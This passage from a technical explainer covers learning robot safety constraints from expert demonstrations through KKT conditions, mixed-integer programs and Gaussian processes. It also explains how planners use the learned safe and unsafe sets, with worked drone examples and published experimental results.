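If $z_4=1$, the last inequality requires the waypoint to be at or above the top of the box. If $z_4=0$, the large $M$ makes that inequality true wherever the waypoint is. The final line ensures that at least one of the four requirements applies.

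Complementary slackness multiplies two unknowns, the multiplier $\lambda$ and the distance $s$ from the waypoint to the edge. Another binary variable, $z$, removes this product through the constraints $\lambda\le Mz$ and $s\le M(1-z)$, which force either the multiplier or the distance to be zero. Stationarity is already linear, because the top of an upright box pushes the drone straight up whatever the box's height, so only the size of the push is unknown. All the conditions are then linear and some variables must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a *mixed-integer linear program*. Standard solvers can search it without trying every combination of 0s and 1s.

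If the shape parameters also change the direction of the push, as they do for an ellipse of unknown proportions, the program contains products of two continuous unknowns and has no exact linear version. The 2020 method replaces each product with a single new variable. The looser program can still show that some states are certainly safe or unsafe, but it can't return the ellipse.

Each demonstration brings its own multipliers and binary variables, and all of them share the same $\theta$:

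$$
\text{find } \theta,\ \{\lambda^j,\nu^j,z^j\}_{j=1}^{N}\quad\text{such that } \xi_j \text{ satisfies the KKT conditions for every } j.
$$

One flight over the box can determine where its top is, and another around it can determine where a side is. The program grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, so demonstrations that never touch the constraint add computation but little information about it.

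The conditions at one waypoint may not determine the rest of the box. At $(1,1)$ only the top edge enters the stationarity equation, so a box with its top at height 1 would satisfy this encoding even if it were far to one side of the waypoint. *Jointly Learning Cost and Constraints from Demonstrations for Safe Trajectory Generation* (Chaubey, Verdoja and Kyrki, 2024) adds the condition that if a waypoint touches one edge, it must also lie between the two perpendicular edges or in line with one of them. Here, that places the box underneath the drone.

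### When the expert is not even locally optimal

People rarely satisfy the equations exactly. Suppose one drone flight uses the waypoint $(1,1)$ and another uses $(1,1.1)$. The first requires $b=1$ and the second requires $b=1.1$, so the exact program has no solution. Chou and colleagues therefore relax stationarity and complementary slackness, and minimise the demonstrations' total violation of these two conditions. They still require every demonstrated state to be safe and every inequality multiplier to be non-negative.

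In the example, the relaxed program returns $b=1$, which fits the first flight perfectly. The second flight passes 0.1 above the limit, which the program in effect treats as slight waste by the pilot. The cost gradient for this flight is 4.4, so its best multiplier is also 4.4, and it violates complementary slackness by $4.4\times0.1=0.44$.

However, if the wall is really 0.8 high and both pilots left a margin, the program still returns $b=1$, because it cannot distinguish habitual caution from the constraint. Here the error is on the safe side, but Chou and colleagues cannot guarantee this in general, because nobody knows how extra cost relates to the size of the violation of the KKT conditions. Their proof that the method never misclassifies a state it marks as certain covers only exact local optima.

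### When the cost is uncertain

Suppose the learner doesn't know how much the pilot cares about height compared with sideways movement. The cost becomes

$$
J=\gamma_1\left[x^2+(2-x)^2\right]+2\gamma_2y^2,
$$

with unknown weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. At $(1,1)$ its gradient is $(0,4\gamma_2)$, so $\lambda=4\gamma_2$. If $\gamma_2$ can be anything from 0.01 to 3, the multiplier can be anything from 0.04 to 12. It is positive throughout that range, so $b=1$ whatever the weight is. The gradient is linear in the weights, so the program can treat them as further unknowns and remain a mixed-integer linear program.

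The result changes if $\gamma_2$ may be zero. A pilot who doesn't care about height has no reason to fly low, so the waypoint $(1,1)$ is compatible with a wall of any height up to the waypoint's, or with no wall at all.

Chou and colleagues tested two sets of possible costs on the same demonstrations of a point avoiding a box. The first set had two weights, on squared horizontal and vertical movement, each between −5 and 5. Negative weights describe an expert who wants the longest possible path. Such an expert would have made the same detours without the box, so the method could not guarantee anything about any state. The second set had 20 weights, on ten different powers of movement in each direction, all between 0.001 and 5. These costs all penalise movement, and the method recovered the box completely. What the method can learn therefore depends much more on which behaviour the permitted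 costs can explain than on the number of unknown weights.

Only the ratios between the cost weights can be determined, because the stationarity equation still balances if every cost weight and every multiplier doubles. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, saw this when two robot arms pulled a rope past an obstacle. The true weights on the rope's tracked points were all 1. The program was allowed values from 0.9 to 1.1 and returned 0.9 for every weight, which kept the ratios correct.

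A designer could avoid these ambiguities by fixing the cost in advance, but a small error in the cost can then make the learned constraint much less accurate. Chaubey and colleagues measured this effect in eight simulated scenes with one to three hidden rectangular obstacles. Their cost assigned weights to the four components of the state, and the weights added up to 1. With the true weights, the program found a solution within ten minutes in all eight scenes, and the overlap between the learned and true obstacles (their shared area divided by their combined area) averaged 0.994. They then raised one weight by 0.005 and lowered another by the same amount. The program found a solution in only three scenes, and the average overlap fell to 0.494. When they reversed the signs of the two changes, the average overlap was 0.744.

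Their program had to explain computer-generated optimal trajectories while satisfying complementary slackness exactly, so it could tolerate little of the error. Because of the time limit, the convergence figures also partly reflect the solver's performance. The experiment is still a good reason to search over a range of costs instead of guessing one.

Chaubey and colleagues learn the cost before the constraint, because the cost influences every step of a trajectory, while an obstacle matters only where the machine touches it. Their algorithm therefore estimates the cost weights separately from every run of three consecutive points, discards the runs whose estimates are statistical outliers, and fits one cost to the rest. It then looks for obstacles that explain the whole trajectory under that cost. In the eight simulated scenes, the estimated weights gave the same overlap as the true weights,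 0.994.

In a test with a real robot arm, a person guided the gripper by hand to drop a ball from a cup into a bucket. The algorithm flagged many runs as outliers only because the person had moved inefficiently. Enough good runs remained to find the constraint, but the researchers name this sensitivity to inefficient movement as one of the method's main limitations.

Both approaches assume that the designer has included the right terms in the cost. If a pilot flies high for the view and no term represents the view, the program can only attribute the extra height to a constraint or a mistake.

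### What local optimality leaves open

Local optimality is a weaker assumption than global optimality, so the same demonstration can reveal less about the constraint. In the waypoint example, we assumed the constraint was a minimum height, so everything below 1 had to be unsafe. If we assume instead that the unsafe region is a box, a thin horizontal plate at height 1 also explains the pilot's choice, because it stops the drone from moving slightly lower. Flying under the plate, through $(1,0.5)$, would have a cost of only 2.5, but a locally optimal pilot may never have considered such a large change of route. A globally optimal pilot would have considered it, so under that assumption $(1,0.5)$ must be unsafe.

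Chou and colleagues prove that, with unlimited demonstrations and samples, the global optimality assumption can identify every unsafe state that the local one can. A globally optimal demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions for local optimality, and it also rules out any constraint that would make a lower-cost trajectory safe. In one of their tests, the global assumption identified a solid region inside the obstacle, while the local assumption identified no area. In another, two separate horizontal lines could have explained the demonstrations, but the method recovered the whole obstacle under either assumption because the designer had specified a single box.

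The theorem compares what can be learned when every lower-cost trajectory is available, but a real sampler finds only some of them. Two larger experiments showed that the KKT method can learn more in practice when the dynamics are complicated or there are many constraints.

### The bartender and the quadrotor

In the first experiment, a robot arm with seven joints had to carry drinks to a customer from a cabinet or from another bartender. A person gave five demonstrations in virtual reality, and the method assumed that these approximately minimised the distance the joints travelled. The constraints had 15 unknown parameters: three for the bar top, two for the cabinet, six for the permitted tilt and rotation of the drink, and four for a box around the customer that the arm should not enter. The box was meant for politeness as much as safety, since a customer may find a large sweeping movement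 from above aggressive.

Chou and colleagues tracked 18 points along the arm because the whole arm had to avoid the furniture. The relaxed program took 17.2 seconds to solve on a laptop, and the method recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely. The 2019 sampling method learned the limits on tilt and rotation fairly well, but it was less accurate when a lower-cost trajectory it had labelled unsafe was actually safe. It did not learn that the bar top or the cabinet was unsafe. Tracking 18 points made its program 18 times larger, which limited how many sampled trajectories it could use.

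The second experiment simulated a quadrotor carrying a fragile load between two buildings. It had 23 unknown parameters: ten for the buildings, six for the permitted orientation, six for the permitted rates of rotation, and one for the strength of the controls. An optimiser generated six demonstrations. The KKT method received only a range for each cost weight, from 0.01 to 3, while the sampling method received the exact cost. Solving the KKT program took 19.4 seconds.

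The two methods did about equally well on some of the simpler limits, such as the safe ranges for rotation rates and control strength, but the sampling method covered much less of the unsafe sets and did poorly on the buildings. Because of inertia, an aircraft cannot change one waypoint without changing its neighbours, so it was hard to sample trajectories that proved a single state unsafe. The sampling method's accuracy also rose and fell as demonstrations were added, because new data could change which constraint seemed to explain a detour.

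The KKT method had an advantage in these experiments because it was given the box shape of the constraints and an exact formula for the dynamics. A designer may not have either of these.

### When the shape is unknown

The quadrotor program was not given the number of buildings. Like the sampling method, it started with one box, and it added a second because no single box could satisfy the KKT conditions of all six demonstrations.

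*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) also adds constraints one at a time, but without binary variables. Its constraints are straight boundaries with unknown slopes. Finding the multipliers for a fixed boundary is a least-squares problem, and so is finding the boundary for fixed multipliers. The algorithm alternates between these two problems, and keeps adding boundaries as long as each one clearly reduces the remaining violation of the KKT conditions. The alternation may settle on a suboptimal solution, and the method assumes linear dynamics and a known cost.

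In a two-dimensional test with ten demonstrations, Papadimitriou and Li found much more of the true safe region than the 2020 method did, and wrongly included about as little of the unsafe region. However, the 2020 method returned only areas that it could guarantee, as rectangles around ten chosen points, while the newer method returned a single best estimate with no guarantee.

Boxes become impractical for curved obstacles, because each box adds binary variables and the solving time can grow exponentially. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) avoids choosing a shape by first working out what the KKT conditions imply about the boundary.

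In the drone example, only the unknown constraint can balance the cost gradient of $(0,4)$ at $(1,1)$, so this waypoint must be on the constraint's boundary. If the multiplier is set to 1, the constraint's gradient has to be $(0,-4)$. The true gradient of $b-y$ is $(0,-1)$, which has the same direction but a different length. The length can't be determined because a steeper constraint with a smaller multiplier would fit equally well, but the direction still shows which way the boundary faces. The method repeats this at every time step and discards points where a different direction would also satisfy the conditions, which can happen when a car brakes or turns just before it reaches the boundary.

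It then fits a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions, to these points and directions. This gives a best estimate of the constraint's value at every state, along with a standard deviation that grows with distance from the data. A cautious designer can treat a state as safe only if it would still be safe with the constraint's value two standard deviations above the estimate.

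The table shows the results of five simulated tests. Each cell lists the percentage of states wrongly marked safe, followed by the percentage wrongly marked unsafe.

| Constraint (number of demonstrations) | Gaussian process, best estimate | Gaussian process, two deviations of margin | 2020 method with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls of a hollow cup (4) | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 5.3 |
| Hills above a height limit, for a car (9) | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 |
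| Two boxes, for a quadrotor (24) | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 |
| A tree-like shape, for a quadrotor (25) | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 |
| An obstacle for a three-joint arm (50) | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 |

The 2020 method made no errors when the obstacle was two boxes and the method was given this information. On the other shapes it wrongly marked far more states as safe. Chou and colleagues stopped its solver after one hour for the car, two for the tree and six for the arm, so those figures partly reflect how slowly the program runs with many boxes. A neural network trained on the same boundary points did worse than the Gaussian process on every shape, wrongly marking between 11 and 53 per cent of states as safe.

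For the car, the margin cuts the share of states wrongly marked safe from 1.7 to 0.07 per cent, but it also forbids most of the map, which is far from any demonstration. Chou and colleagues consider this caution partly desirable, since there may be obstacles where no expert went. The method needs many boundary points to be less cautious. It handles curved obstacles better than the relaxed 2020 program does, but it handles imperfect experts less well because it assumes that demonstrations are exactly locally optimal.

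### Choosing which demonstrations to request

If the Gaussian process needs more boundary points, a designer can ask the expert for them. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025) uses the fitted process to choose which tasks the expert demonstrates. It samples several plausible constraints from the process and finds the state on each constraint's boundary where the process is most uncertain. It then uses that state to choose the task's start and goal.

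Placing them on opposite sides works if the obstacle bulges outwards there. If the boundary curves inwards, like the inside of a bowl, the algorithm searches for them along the line perpendicular to the boundary. Because the shape is unknown, the algorithm requests both kinds of task, adds the demonstrations to the data, and refits the process.

The researchers compared the method with randomly chosen tasks by checking how many sampled states each one classified correctly.

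| Simulated machine and constraint | Chosen tasks | Random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first constraint | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second constraint | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third constraint | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the tasks reduced the share of misclassified states from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent. For the wheeled robot, most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles, where accuracy is most likely to matter for planning. The researchers also found the method more accurate than random tasks on a real seven-joint arm, but they gave no percentage because a seven-dimensional space is too large to sample properly.

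An optimiser supplied the demonstrations in the simulations, so the tests do not show how well the method works when people answer the requests imperfectly. A human expert would also need to be able to refuse a request, because some can be impossible. The algorithm required only a 55 per cent probability of safety for most starts and goals, and 30 per cent for some.

### Learning from video

The methods above need a record of the machine's state and a model of how it moves. Both are hard to get for a rope, because a few numbers can't describe its state and there is no known simple formula for how it bends. Reinforcement-learning methods can handle unknown dynamics, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these methods need data on behaviour beyond the expert's own. Qiu and colleagues instead extend the KKT approach to video from a camera that also measures depth.

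Their system picks out a few points on each object, tracks them in three dimensions, and trains a neural network to predict how they move. The network replaces the dynamics formula in the KKT conditions. The unknown constraints are minimum or maximum distances between points and objects, and limits on tilt. For a task with several stages, the mixed-integer program also finds the boundaries between stages. Its estimates of the stage boundaries and distance limits from a knot-tying demonstration were close to the true values.

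The program usually starts with many more possible constraints than the expert obeyed. It first discards those that the demonstrations never touched. It then loosens each remaining constraint slightly and solves the problem again. If the demonstrations look just as optimal as before, the program drops that constraint because it was not needed to explain them.

Two of the tests used only videos of a person. In one, the person poured from a cup into a container, and in the other, moved a hammer around an obstacle and onto a shelf. Learning the constraints took 3.5 and 5.4 seconds, respectively, with errors in the required clearance of 2.0 and 0.4 centimetres. A robot arm then performed each task five times from different starting positions, satisfying the learned constraints and reaching the goal every time.

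Qiu and colleagues also compared the learned constraint with a learned cost. In 1,000 simulated trials with a small car, the planner with the learned constraint always avoided the obstacle, while a planner with a cost learned by inverse reinforcement learning avoided it in only 7 per cent of trials. But the method used to learn that cost was designed for reaching goals and does not consider constraints, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-designed penalty for approaching the obstacle would have performed.

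A third method, which imitates the movement of the tracked points, kept the learned distance in only 18 per cent of trials but avoided the obstacle in 99.7 per cent. The learned distance was therefore much stricter than necessary to avoid the obstacle.

Errors in the video tracking cause roughly proportional errors in the learned constraint. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre to the tracked points, the learned clearance for the car was off by about 1.5 centimetres. When they raised the standard deviation to 5 centimetres, it was off by 7.4 centimetres.

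## How can a planner query learned safe and unsafe sets?

A few demonstrations are usually consistent with many candidate constraints, and a planner may have to act before more data arrive. It can still enter any state that all the candidates permit, and it must avoid any state that they all forbid. If the candidates disagree about a state, the demonstrations don't determine whether it is safe, and the planner needs some other rule.

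### Checking a single state

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of constraint parameters $\theta$ for which every demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions with some choice of multipliers. As before, $g(p,\theta)\le 0$ means that the constraint with parameters $\theta$ permits state $p$. In their work on locally optimal demonstrations, Chou and colleagues define the guaranteed safe and guaranteed unsafe sets as

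$$
\mathcal{G}_{\text{safe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}}\{p: g(p,\theta)\le 0\},\qquad
\mathcal{G}_{\text{unsafe}}=\bigcap_{\theta\in\mathcal{F}}\{p: g(p,\theta)>0\}.
$$

There are usually infinitely many candidates, so the solver looks for a counterexample instead of checking each one. To test whether $p$ is guaranteed safe, it adds the requirement $g(p,\theta)>0$ to the mixed-integer program, which forces $p$ to be unsafe. If the program has no solution, no candidate forbids $p$. To test whether $p$ is guaranteed unsafe, the solver then replaces that requirement with $g(p,\theta)\le 0$, which forces $p$ to be safe, and solves the program again.

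| Solution with $p$ unsafe? | Solution with $p$ safe? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Guaranteed safe |
| Yes | No | Guaranteed unsafe |
| Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| No | No | No candidate fits the demonstrations |

Suppose the planner must check whether $(1,0.5)$ is safe, given the drone that flew from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ through the waypoint $(1,1)$. If the constraint is a minimum height $b$, only $b=1$ satisfies the KKT conditions. Requiring $(1,0.5)$ to be safe would mean $b\le 0.5$, so the program has no solution and the state is guaranteed unsafe.

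Now suppose the obstacle is a narrow box halfway along the route, with an unknown top and bottom. The KKT conditions fix the top at height 1 but leave the bottom free. A box from 0 to 1 and a box from 0.9 to 1 both fit the demonstration, but only the first contains $(1,0.5)$, so that state is undetermined. If the designer knows that the box stands on the ground, the thinner box is ruled out and $(1,0.5)$ is guaranteed unsafe again. The state $(1,1.5)$ is guaranteed safe in all of these cases because it is above the top of every candidate.

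The same query works when the cost is uncertain, because the program can also search over the cost weights. A state is then guaranteed safe only if it is safe for every permitted combination of cost and constraint. If the pilot may not have cared about height, the query cannot determine whether $(1,0.5)$ is safe, even with the minimum-height family.

### Why the guarantee holds

These answers are correct if the true constraint belongs to the assumed family, with parameters $\theta^\star$, and every demonstration is exactly locally optimal. Every demonstration then satisfies the KKT conditions under $\theta^\star$, so $\theta^\star$ is in $\mathcal{F}$. Every member of $\mathcal{F}$ permits a guaranteed safe state, so the true constraint does too. The same argument applies to guaranteed unsafe states. Both sets are therefore *conservative*, meaning they may miss some safe or unsafe states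 but never misclassify one.

The proof requires only that $\theta^\star$ is among the candidates, so adding more candidates keeps the guarantees valid but may leave more states undetermined. Chou and colleagues can therefore use the relaxed program for ellipses, which accepts some constraints that the exact conditions would reject.

If the family doesn't contain the true constraint, no $\theta^\star$ exists and the proof fails at its first step. The query can then return "guaranteed safe" for an unsafe state, as it would for the drill with a second band of dangerous speeds.

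The other premise fails when the expert is not exactly locally optimal. The learner then has to use the relaxed program, which minimises violation of the KKT conditions, and the true constraint may not be among those that fit best. Suppose one pilot flies over an empty spot at height 1 for no reason, while another flies over a real obstacle at height 0.5. A third flies low between the two spots, so no single box can explain both detours. With the drone's cost function, a box at the empty spot leaves a violation of 2, and a box at the real obstacle leaves a violation of 4. If the family allows only one box, the program will put it at the empty spot and mark the real obstacle as safe.

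A designer could guard against this by keeping every constraint whose violation is below some tolerance. A large enough tolerance would keep the true constraint among the candidates, but there is no general rule for how large it has to be. Chou and colleagues report that in practice the sets tend to remain conservative, as they did in the bartender experiment.

### Extracting safe regions in advance

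Solving an integer program for every state that a planner considers can be slow. The alternative is to find whole regions of guaranteed safe states before planning begins. For a chosen centre $p$, the solver looks for the nearest state $q$ that some candidate forbids:

$$
\text{minimise } \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|q-p\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\quad g(q,\theta)>0,\quad \theta\in\mathcal{F}.
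$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference in any one coordinate, so the states within $\varepsilon$ of $p$ form a box. No candidate forbids anything inside that box. If the drone must stay at a height of at least 1 and $p$ is $(1,1.4)$, the nearest forbidden states are 0.4 below it. The safe box extends from 1 to 1.8 in height and from 0.6 to 1.4 sideways. Repeating the calculation with other centres gradually fills the guaranteed safe set with boxes. Swapping the inequality, so that the solver finds the nearest state that some candidate permits, gives boxes of guaranteed unsafe states.

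Afterwards, the planner only needs to compare each state's coordinates with the edges of the boxes. A plan is guaranteed safe if every state on it lies in at least one safe box. If two consecutive states lie in the same box, the straight line between them does too.

For the bartender arm, with 15 unknown parameters, extracting a box took 12.1 seconds on average, and a three-way query about a single state took 16.4 seconds. For the quadrotor, with 23 unknown parameters, the averages were 43.0 seconds per box and 26.6 seconds per query. Extracting a hundred boxes would therefore take about 20 minutes for the arm and 72 minutes for the quadrotor. The designer extracts the boxes only once and can reuse them for any later task with the same constraint. Chou and colleagues passed the extracted regions to standard planners, which found new safe trajectories for both machines.

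### Querying during the search

A planner can also run the three-way query whenever it needs to check a state. This avoids mapping regions the plan will never approach, and it works for some constraints that the box calculation cannot handle. With a curved constraint, for instance, making the nearby state $q$ an unknown introduces products that the mixed-integer linear program does not allow, and testing a fixed state avoids these products.

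Chou and colleagues tested this with a seven-joint arm moving a heavy object near glassware. The gripper had to stay outside an elliptical cylinder around the glasses. Two demonstrations were enough for the queries to classify every state correctly. The researchers then replaced the usual collision check with the query in a planner that improves a trajectory by repeatedly sampling variations of it. A query took 0.073 seconds on average over ten trials, and two new plans took 2 and 6 minutes.

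Even if the queries took up all of that time, the faster plan could have included only about 1,600 of them and the slower one about 4,900. At the bartender arm's 16.4 seconds per query, 1,600 queries would take more than seven hours. Querying during the search is therefore practical for a small program like the glassware one, but for larger programs it is better to extract regions first. The researchers suggest starting each query from the solution of an earlier one, since the planner tends to check neighbouring states.

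### When there is no guaranteed safe route

The guaranteed safe set may be tiny or split into pieces with no guaranteed safe path between them. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* that this is normal outside the laboratory. In a cluttered home, for example, a robot arm's route is guaranteed safe only if the demonstrations encountered each of the many obstacles around the arm.

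As a fallback, the planner can avoid only the states that are guaranteed unsafe. The resulting plan is "not definitely unsafe", which is a very weak assurance. If the drone's obstacle is a box of unknown depth, no state is guaranteed unsafe, so this rule permits the straight line from start to goal.

The planner can also stop and ask for a demonstration that would resolve the uncertainty. If an expert later flew through $(1,0.3)$, the bottom of the box could be no lower than 0.3, and everything below 0.3 would be guaranteed safe. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* automates these requests when the constraint is represented by a Gaussian process. The robot has to wait for the expert, which may be acceptable for a new kitchen task but not for a drone already in the air.

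The planner can also enter undetermined space deliberately, but then it needs an estimate of the risk. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the consequences of a violation. A robot arm that slowly bumps a shelf can back away and try another route, but a drone that flies into a wall may not be able to try again.

### Planning with a belief over constraints

In the uncertainty-aware method, Chou and colleagues assign a probability to every candidate constraint. The designer chooses a prior $p(\theta)$, which describes how plausible each constraint is before any demonstrations. The method then discards every constraint that fails the KKT conditions and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1:

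$$
b(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)}{\int_{\mathcal{F}}p(\theta')\,d\theta'}\ \text{ for }\theta\in\mathcal{F},\qquad b(\theta)=0\ \text{ otherwise}.
$$

The probability that a plan is safe is the total probability of the constraints that permit the whole plan.

In the drone example, suppose that heights are measured from the starting level and that the bottom of the box is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. A waypoint at height $y$, below the top of the box, is safe with probability $(1-y)/2$, and the flight has cost $2+2y^2$.

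| Height of waypoint | Cost | Probability of safety | Cost divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (over the box) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| −0.41 | 2.34 | 0.71 | 3.31 |
| −0.8 | 3.28 | 0.90 | 3.64 |
| −1 (under every possible box) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

A planner that accepts only guaranteed safe states incurs a cost of 4. If the designer allows a 10 per cent risk, the best waypoint is at −0.8 and the cost falls to 3.28. The designer can also ask for the safest plan available, or minimise the ratio of cost to probability of safety, which here gives a waypoint at −0.41. Flying through that waypoint carries a 29 per cent chance of hitting the box, so minimising the ratio is suitable only when a violation is little worse than a change of route.

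These probabilities apply to whole plans. Suppose the drone has to pass under the box twice at height 0. Each pass has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, but if the first is safe, the second must be too, because the box hasn't moved. The whole plan therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being safe. Treating the passes as independent would wrongly give 25 per cent.

Real constraints have many parameters, and the set $\mathcal{F}$ can have a complicated shape. When the unsafe set is a union of boxes, Chou and colleagues recover $\mathcal{F}$ by finding the largest box of parameter values that all fit the demonstrations, removing it, and repeating until nothing is left. They prove that this ends after finitely many steps and that the boxes cover all of $\mathcal{F}$.

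The planner then chooses a trajectory and some boxes of candidate constraints such that the trajectory satisfies every constraint in those boxes. The share of $\mathcal{F}$ that the boxes fill is a lower bound on the probability that the trajectory is safe under a uniform prior. The planner can use only a few boxes, so it may miss a better trajectory, but the bound still holds for the one it returns. For complicated dynamics or constraint shapes, the planner uses a sample of candidates instead, which doesn't guarantee a lower bound.

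### Replanning after new evidence

A robot can also learn about the constraint as it moves. Suppose the drone tries to pass at −0.41 and touches the box. The bottom of the box must then be lower than −0.41, so the method discards all the other candidates and plans a lower route. It can prepare alternative plans in advance if there are only a few places where the first plan might fail.

Chou and colleagues first tested this on a simulated quadrotor carrying a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of uncertain size. The weight affected how much control effort the quadrotor could safely use. The single demonstration used a squared control effort of up to 97.85, so levels up to that were guaranteed safe, while levels from there to 100 were doubtful. No plan could reach the goal within 30 time steps and satisfy every candidate constraint. The best initial plan flew over every possible obstacle,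 but its control effort sometimes entered the doubtful range.

The researchers drew the true constraint at random from the candidates and counted violations before the quadrotor reached its goal:

| Planner | Average number of violations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief over all candidates | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| As many sampled candidates as one plan could satisfy | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Avoiding only guaranteed unsafe states, with a small buffer | 9.10 | 4.65 |

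The belief-based planner did best, but its initial plan satisfied 69.1 per cent of the candidates, so nearly a third of runs included at least one violation. The predicted probabilities closely matched the frequencies in 500,000 simulated trials. However, the trials drew the true constraint from the same uniform distribution that the planner used, so the match shows that the calculation was right for that distribution. A real obstacle may not follow it.

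The results can depend considerably on the prior the designer chooses. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior that gives larger boxes more probability, and it produced more cautious routes. In the drone example, making each box's probability proportional to its height would lower the probability that the waypoint at −0.8 is safe from 90 to 81 per cent, even though the demonstration is the same.

In another experiment, a simulated seven-joint arm had to move from below a shelf to above it after two demonstrations. The arm swung around the uncertain part of the shelf and hit a box that the demonstrations had not revealed. Its sensors showed only that some point on the end of the arm had made contact. No single box was consistent with both the contact and the earlier data, so the method added a second box to the constraint family and planned a wider route. The joints travelled 8.19 radians in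 total, compared with 18.24 radians without the demonstrations and the assumption of box-shaped obstacles, and 143.31 radians with a planner that ignored possible obstacles until it hit them.

This example also shows how the method can recover from a wrong constraint family. But the contradiction appeared only because the arm had hit something, so this is useful only where such contact is acceptable.

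The third experiment avoided that problem. A simulated quadrotor had to fly through a maze after five demonstrations, which showed that there were five obstacles but gave little information about their size. Its laser scanner had a range of two metres. Chou and colleagues required every plan to let the quadrotor see a possibly unsafe state early enough to brake before reaching it. Under the simplified dynamics used for planning, a wrong guess about an obstacle could therefore cause a detour but not a crash.

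With this precaution, the belief-based planner's control effort averaged 1.28. The planner that used only guaranteed safe states required 6.29, because it took a long detour to avoid every possible obstacle. An optimistic planner averaged 5.51, since it often explored a likely dead end and had to turn back. The result is good evidence for entering undetermined space when the robot can see far enough ahead to stop. Here the planner still treated collisions as forbidden and risked only a longer route.

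Computing time limits how quickly a robot can use new evidence. Adding a laser scan with 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because the scanner showed whether each point was safe or unsafe. Adding one contact with 300 possible locations took 30 minutes, because the solver had to consider which of those locations had caused it.

### Probability limits with a Gaussian process

The 2021 Gaussian-process method can't give the three-way answers above, because a normal distribution has no upper limit. Even a state that the expert visited has some small probability of being unsafe under the fitted process. Chou and colleagues therefore require each plan to meet a probability limit:

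$$
\Pr\big(g(p_1)\le 0,\ \dots,\ g(p_K)\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,
$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are the states on the plan and $\delta$ is the permitted risk.

The limit applies to all the states together. If a plan has 20 states and each is safe with probability 0.99, the whole plan is safe with probability 0.82 if the states are independent, and 0.99 if they are always safe or unsafe together. Neighbouring states usually have similar constraint values, so the real probability is in between. A Gaussian process includes the correlations between states, so the planner can calculate the joint probability directly.

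The planner builds a tree of possible routes from the start by repeatedly extending a branch towards a randomly chosen state. Before adding a state, it calculates the joint probability that the entire route from the start to that state is safe. It adds the state only if that probability meets the limit, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

Planning took an average of three minutes for a car on hilly ground, 90 seconds for a quadrotor near a tree-like obstacle, and two minutes for a three-joint arm. For the car, calculating the joint probabilities took half of that time. The paper shows five plans for the car and six for the quadrotor, and all eleven satisfied the true constraint. Eleven plans are too few to confirm the 90 per cent figure, because a planner that succeeds 85 per cent of the time would also produce eleven successes in a row about one time in six.

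The probability guarantee assumes that the true constraint is a typical sample from the fitted Gaussian process. This assumption is weaker than assuming a fixed number of boxes, but it can still be wrong. For example, the process favours smooth functions, so it fits the sharp edges of a box somewhat poorly. A limit of 0.9 is also loose for dangerous work. A robot that did 20 separate jobs at exactly that limit would violate the constraint on two of them on average. A stricter limit would keep the robot closer to the demonstrated routes, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may already restrict a robot more than necessary.

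### Adding margins to constraints learned from video

Qiu and colleagues developed Keypoint Constraint Learning (KCL) for video. A *keypoint* is a tracked point on an object, such as the rim of a cup. For each constraint it keeps, KCL returns a single best estimate, such as the minimum distance between a keypoint and the centre of an obstacle. It does not retain the full set of candidates, so the planner allows for uncertainty by adding margins to the estimate.

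Let $d$ be the learned clearance, $p_t$ the planned position of the keypoint at step $t$, and $c_t$ the centre of the obstacle. The planner requires

$$
\|p_t-c_t\|\ge d+m+r_t,
$$

where $m$ allows for errors in the learned clearance and $r_t$ allows for errors in predicting the motion. The planner enforces this as a hard constraint.

To calculate $r_t$, the method first measures the neural network's one-step prediction errors on data it was not trained on. It then works out how far those errors could push the keypoint away from the plan by step $t$, allowing for the robot's corrections along the way. For example, if each step adds at most 1 centimetre of error, the total could reach 20 centimetres after 20 steps without corrections, but it stays below 2 centimetres if the robot removes half of the accumulated error at each step. The margin protects the robot only as long as the real prediction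 errors stay within the measured range.

For $m$, Qiu and colleagues prove a bound on how much errors in tracking and in the dynamics model can change the learned constraint. With one distance constraint, the error in the squared clearance is at most

$$
2dr+r^2+\kappa\,\epsilon_f\,\bar\nu,
$$

where $r$ is the combined position error of the keypoint and the obstacle's centre. In the last term, $\epsilon_f$ is the error in the network's estimate of how the next positions depend on the current positions and controls. The factor $\bar\nu$ bounds the multipliers of the dynamics, and $\kappa$ measures how sensitive the learned clearance is to such errors. The theorem assumes that the cost weights are known and that the errors do not change which constraints the expert was touching. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* also analyses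 how a wrong dynamics model affects the learned constraint.

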